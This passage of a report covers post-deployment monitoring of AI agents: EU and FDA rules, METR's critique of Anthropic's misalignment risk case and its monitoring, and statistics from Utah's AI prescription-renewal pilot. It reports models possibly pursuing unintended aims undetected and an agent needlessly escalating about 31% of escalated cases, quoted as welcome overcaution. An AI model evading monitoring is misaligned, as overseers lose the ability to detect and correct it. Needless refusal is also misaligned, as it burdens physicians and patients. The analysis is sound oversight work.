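Rao and colleagues report other obstacles that adding reviewers would not remove. The correct answers needed to check the agent's work are often late, expensive or unavailable. Pop-up surveys tend to attract replies only from unhappy users, so they cannot replace a random sample. One participant said it was often unclear what to do after monitoring had found an anomaly. A retailer should therefore decide before launch who can pause its agent and what result would require a pause.

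### Legal duties to monitor

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after launch. According to the online guide *EU AI Act · Article 72*, the provider must actively collect and review data on how the system performs, and respond to what it finds. As adopted in 2024, Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks, under a plan that the provider writes, but sets no sample size, review fraction or drift threshold. The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that assesses people's creditworthiness generally would.

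The rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), states that late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Those standards could eventually supply the missing numbers, but by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

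The US Food and Drug Administration also asks manufacturers to propose their own test methods and acceptance criteria for planned changes to AI-enabled medical devices. Its December 2024 guidance sets no universal sample size or drift threshold.

A law requiring every firm to review the same fraction of its agents' work would work badly, because small firms would get too few reviews to learn much and large firms would have to do far more than necessary. A rule could instead set the highest acceptable upper bound and require deployers to measure what share of problems their reviewers catch.

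Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would create friction and might not improve safety. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the hospital where staff began dismissing most drug alerts shows that the concern is real. Anthropic wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively. Regulators would still need a way to test this, since a person who can stop an agent may notice few of its errors.

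### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some deployers may hope to rely on their supplier's monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The argument is based on the models' limited ability to act covertly, evidence about their aims, and safeguards. These safeguards include automated monitoring after a model has acted and measures that block actions before they happen.

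Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

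METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it did not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but it redacted nothing.

The doubt about detection is the most serious criticism. A finding of low risk is worth little if the monitoring system would have produced it even when the risk was high. Kaplan dealt with the same problem by stating how large a drift each test could have missed. Confidence based on limited capability also weakens with each stronger model. Even excellent monitoring by Anthropic would not show the retailer whether its agent follows the returns policy, because Anthropic is looking for catastrophic behaviour and has no reason to check individual refunds.

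## Case report: Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has been testing an AI agent, owned by the health-technology company Doctronic, that renews prescriptions. A written plan reduces human review in stages. The law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The service opened in January 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient pays $4 and chooses from about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma.

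### The review plan

The plan is part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for a term of 12 months. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a prescription database, for a more recent version of the prescription. The agent then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it sends the pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it passes the request to a physician. The agent may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

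| Phase | Patients | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Physicians check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Physicians check every renewal afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | Physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month |

For the third phase, the plan calls for "a structured sampling approach" but does not require random selection. If Doctronic chose the cases, the upper bounds for random samples would not apply. The monthly sample also covers only renewals the system has processed, so it could miss patients whom the agent wrongly turned away. The plan provides for a separate quarterly analysis of cases that went to physicians.

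Published accounts disagree about the size of the first phase. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review 250 renewals in each class of drug. In March, the commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gave the figure in the agreement, 250 patients in total. The state has since amended the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so that each group of medicines moves to phase two separately, once the service has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

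Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that physicians check 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires them to check every case. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3% if they checked every case and 3% if they checked 10%.

### Thresholds for moving on

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure before review is reduced, including how often physicians agree with the agent, but it sets no minimum for that rate. The office could approve reduced review whether physicians agreed with the agent 99% of the time or 85%.

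Legion Health, another company in Utah's programme, has an agreement that sets numerical thresholds. Its system must agree with physicians on more than 98% of 250 renewals and then on more than 99% of 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. The table gives points on the acceptance curves of the two stages.

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first stage | Chance of passing the second stage |
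|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 13% | under 0.01% |

A system that passes the first stage with four disagreements could still have a true disagreement rate as high as 3.6%, the exact 95% upper bound. Nine disagreements in the second stage give a bound of about 1.6%. If reviewers judge every case correctly, a system that gets 3% of renewals wrong has about a 13% chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. The first stage is therefore a weak filter on its own, but this matters less if physicians promptly review every case in the second stage, because they could then halt a bad system after a few dozen patients.

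If reviewers catch only 60% of errors, the bounds on the error rate rise to about 6.0% and 2.6%. Poor reviewers also make the test easier to pass. If reviewers caught only a fifth of the errors, a system that was wrong 9% of the time would pass Legion's first stage in about half of attempts.

Because the agreement sets no numerical threshold, the office can hold back a system with few disagreements if one of them is dangerous, or accept one whose reviewers often object over trivial matters. The agreement could set a minimum and still leave the office some discretion. Without a threshold, a patient reading the agreement cannot tell what level of performance the state considers good enough.

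### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the trial's first five months. The percentages below come from Fierce Healthcare and from TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent recommended renewal | 72% of cases |
| The first physician agreed | 91% of those renewals |
| The first or a second physician agreed | 97% of those renewals |
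| The agent passed the case to a physician | 28% of cases |
| The physician agreed that this was necessary | 69% of those escalations |
| The physician considered it overcautious | 31% of those escalations |

Neither agreement rate for renewals would have met Legion's first threshold of at most four objections in a batch of 250. A 9% disagreement rate would mean about 22 objections, and a 3% rate would mean seven or eight.

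The 97% figure needs careful interpretation because the second physicians reviewed only renewals that the first physician had not approved. Their opinions could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If they had ignored the merits and approved 91% of the renewals they saw, the combined figure would have been 99%. No second physician checked the 91% that the first physicians approved, so any errors among those approvals still count as agreements.

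The other 3% are the most informative cases. Two physicians could have approved each of these renewals, and neither did. These cases make up about a third of the first physicians' objections, far more than the 9% expected if the second physicians had approved at random. So the objections were not all a matter of individual taste, although some may have been.

An objection did not necessarily mean that the renewal would have hurt anyone. According to TechTarget, the physicians who disagreed wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Whether renewing without it was an error depends on the standard. If a guideline requires a recent kidney test, a renewal without one is wrong even if the patient turns out to be healthy. If the test is merely desirable, the physician and the agent may both have made acceptable choices. In its status report after about three months, *Doctronic AI Regulatory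 Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that the disagreements reported so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", based on analyses supplied by Doctronic.

The overcautious escalations amount to about 9% of all cases. They take up physicians' time and inconvenience patients, but they are much safer mistakes than wrong renewals. TechTarget quotes the office's view that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system, and reports that the office is not rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. But besides the cases physicians thought were safe, a retuned agent would probably renew some prescriptions that they had wanted to see. The earlier agreement rate would then no longer describe the agent, so the count of 250 ought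 to start again.

Doctronic's application to the state had cited a much higher figure. In a study of 500 urgent-care visits, its treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2% of the time. Oskowitz and his co-founder Matt Pavelle were among the study's authors. The gap between 99.2% and 91% does not show that the agent got worse, because urgent care is a different task from renewing a long-term prescription. The state needed new reviews because a result from one task may reveal little about another.

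### Who did the reviewing

The physicians whose reviews produced these figures work with Doctronic, which benefits when they agree with its agent. Nothing published shows that they were lenient, and their 9% objection rate is, if anything, evidence that they did not approve renewals automatically. However, Doctronic's interest in their agreement grows as it approaches the point at which it can stop paying for prior review, and a numerical threshold would strengthen that interest. A threshold is therefore most useful when someone outside the company does the reviews or rechecks a random sample of them.

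A second limitation would affect independent reviewers too. The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the agent had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine and the agent failed to ask, both the agent and the physician could approve the renewal without knowing about it. The review plan says that physicians will assess the accuracy of the medication history, but they can do that only if they have another source to compare it with, and Surescripts supplies part of one. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no sign in public documents that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes, and they noted that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

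The same problem limits what anyone can conclude from Doctronic's statement that there have been no adverse events. In phase one, a physician had to authorise every renewal, so the record covers the agent and the physicians together and gives little evidence of what the agent would do alone. The agreement also requires Doctronic to report adverse outcomes only if it becomes aware of them. A patient who fell ill after a bad renewal might go to their own doctor or a hospital, and Doctronic might never hear about it.

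A company-employed physician can still catch mistakes in individual cases, but using the same physician's verdicts to measure the agent's error rate is a problem. The state could get a sounder measure by selecting 250 renewals at random and having outside physicians assess each patient from the full medical record before they see the agent's decision. This would cost far more per case than the current review, but it would also show how often the agent and the company's physician both reach the wrong decision because of the information the agent gathered.

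### Many medicines, few patients

The original list contained 192 medicines, so if each of the first 250 patients renewed one, each medicine would have received an average of 1.3 reviews. Even if every medicine were equally popular, about 52 would have received no reviews by chance. Real demand is uneven, so the number would probably be higher.

An overall agreement rate could then hide a serious problem with one drug. Nonalgorithmic notes that levothyroxine, for thyroid disease, and the heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan require blood tests for safe use. Renewing an allergy tablet is a simpler decision. If the sample contained 245 simple renewals and five for a drug that needs close monitoring, finding no errors in those five would be compatible with an error rate of 45% for that drug. Under the original rule, the agent could still have started renewing that drug without prior review.

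The amended rule is a clear improvement. The agreement's formulary sorts the medicines into nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and eye drugs. If the state's groups match those classes, completing phase one for all of them will take 2,250 prescriptions instead of 250. But the cardiovascular class has about 40 medicines, so each would get an average of six reviews. The state might learn more by grouping drugs by the checks that a safe renewal requires, such as a kidney test or a blood-pressure reading, than by the part of the body they treat.

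A sample of 250 prescriptions may also amount to fewer than 250 independent pieces of evidence, because some patients account for several. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine, and those decisions rely on much of the same medical history.

According to the FAQ, the state has removed two medicines from Doctronic's list, butalbital for headaches and flecainide for irregular heartbeats. Under the original rule, the agent could have reached phase two without a physician ever reviewing a flecainide renewal.

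### The dispute with physicians

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter dated 20 April. The board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. According to TechTarget, it asked the state to suspend the pilot and argued that a renewal involves reassessing the patient, adjusting doses and watching for side effects and new interactions. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, told the Associated Press in a personal capacity that patients' histories have often changed when they come back after six months.

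The state replied the next day with the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which acknowledged that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The state's main answer, according to TechTarget, was that the pilot was still in phase one, with a physician reviewing every recommendation, and that the agent could not change treatment or prescribe anything new. This answered fears about immediate harm well, but it did not settle whether the agent should later act alone, which the pilot is designed to test.

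The two sides were also using different standards of correctness. Doctronic's application says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. An agent that asks about side effects and interactions every time might improve on that practice. The board compares the agent with a physician who reassesses the patient. An agreement rate based on the agent's own notes does not show which standard is right, and the published results include no error rate for ordinary renewals by human physicians.

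In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to a patient's existing electronic record a condition of the pilot. It compared the advantages of access with the information that clinicians elsewhere in US healthcare usually have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is a reasonable way to decide what is fair to require of Doctronic, but the full record is valuable for measuring errors even if most clinicians manage without it, because it can expose mistakes that both the agent and a hurried physician would make.

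Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, but Doctronic's agent cannot. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was "clear, independently validated evidence" of their safety and effectiveness. TechTarget quotes Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes a product after it wins approval and faces less scrutiny the second time. Her warning is relevant to Doctronic because the company plans to approve more requests and add medicines.

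Oversight has changed since the spring. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. The medical board now has a working group that meets the AI office regularly, and outside clinicians review new proposals. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that the state was adding pilots in acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

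The rules for those newer pilots address several weaknesses in Doctronic's plan. According to the FAQ, two independent physicians must approve every AI-generated prescription in the first stage. To advance, a system needs at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and must never have missed a condition that should have stopped it. Later, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month. A severe adverse event returns the system to full prior review, much as an error brings back full inspection in Dodge's plan for factories.

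The 95% threshold is looser than Legion's. Over 250 cases it would allow 12 disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 7.7%. How the state counts disagreement could also decide who passes. The same Doctronic renewal decisions would have failed if counted as 91% agreement and passed if counted as 97%.

### Results through September

Later figures come from data that Doctronic gave the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data and published them with the radio station KUER on 22 October. Nonalgorithmic reports that the service received 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. That is about a quarter, well below the 72% of cases in which the agent had recommended renewal during the first five months. The two figures probably count different things, since some patients may have given up,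 failed the identity check or asked for a medicine not on the list before the agent reached a decision.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and there was a safety concern. If physicians had reviewed 600 renewals, that would be 2.2%, slightly more than Legion's first threshold allows for all disagreements. With fewer reviews, the share would be higher. The 13 cases are also more serious than ordinary disagreements, but they do not show that 13 patients were harmed, since a physician could still stop a renewal in phase one.

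The state has begun an independent review of Doctronic's results using ten volunteer clinicians, which partly addresses the objection to company-employed reviewers. How much the review adds depends on whether the volunteers see a random sample, including renewals that Doctronic's physicians approved, and whether they can consult anything beyond the agent's notes.

Doctronic was still in phase one in August, according to Fierce Healthcare, although Perrone had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The amended rule may explain the delay. Fewer than 600 completed renewals can bring at most two drug classes to 250 each. At the same pace of about 67 a month, completing 250 in all nine classes would take nearly three years, and longer for the less common drugs. According to the FAQ, a pilot can last at most three years, including extensions.

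Doctronic's first 12-month term ended in October 2026, and it needed a decision from the office to continue. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available to patients.

### How long drift could go unnoticed

If Doctronic does reach phase three, its reviewers will have few cases for detecting a change. The 2,317 requests in nine months average about 257 a month, so reviewing 5–10% means reading about 13 to 26 cases a month. Even if all of them were correct, one month's reviews would be compatible with an error rate as high as 21% when reviewing 5% of cases, or 11% when reviewing 10%.

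Using a CUSUM to combine the months would help. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 260 reviews (range 230 to 300) by the earlier estimate, which the table applies to Doctronic's volume.

| Share reviewed | Reviews a month | Likely time to detect the rise | Range | Wrong decisions in the likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 20 months | 18 to 23 months | 156 |
| 10% | 26 | 10 months | 9 to 12 months | 78 |

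At the lower fraction, the alarm would usually come long after a 12-month agreement had expired, and perhaps after several changes of model.

The delay would be even longer if "processed renewals" means only those that the AI completes. At 67 renewals a month, a 10% sample is about seven cases, and detection would take more than three years. Detection would take about four months even if every renewal were reviewed. Demand may grow if patients no longer have to wait for a physician, but the state cannot assume that when it sets the review fraction.

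Some of the delay is avoidable. At this volume, the CUSUM in the table would go decades between false alarms. Lowering its alarm level from 4 to 3 would reduce the average delay to seven months at a 10% review fraction, with a false alarm only about once every nine years. The state could also set a minimum number of reviews instead of a percentage. To detect the rise in about three months, Doctronic's physicians would need to review around 87 cases a month, or a third of requests at the present volume.

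If reviewers continued to question 9% of sound renewals, detecting a rise in real errors from 1% to 3% would take about four times as many reviews as it would without those objections, at the same rate of false alarms. A second check of each objection would filter out most objections to sound renewals, and 26 reviews a month would produce only two or three objections to check.

The monthly reports could reveal some changes without additional review, because the agreement already requires Doctronic to count the requests its agent accepts and denies. Suppose the agent normally passes 28% of cases to a physician. With 257 cases a month, chance would usually move that figure by no more than about 5.5 percentage points, so a fall to 18% after the company tuned its system would stand out in the first month. The state would then have a reason to restore prior review while physicians checked whether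 the extra renewals were safe, which the count could not show.
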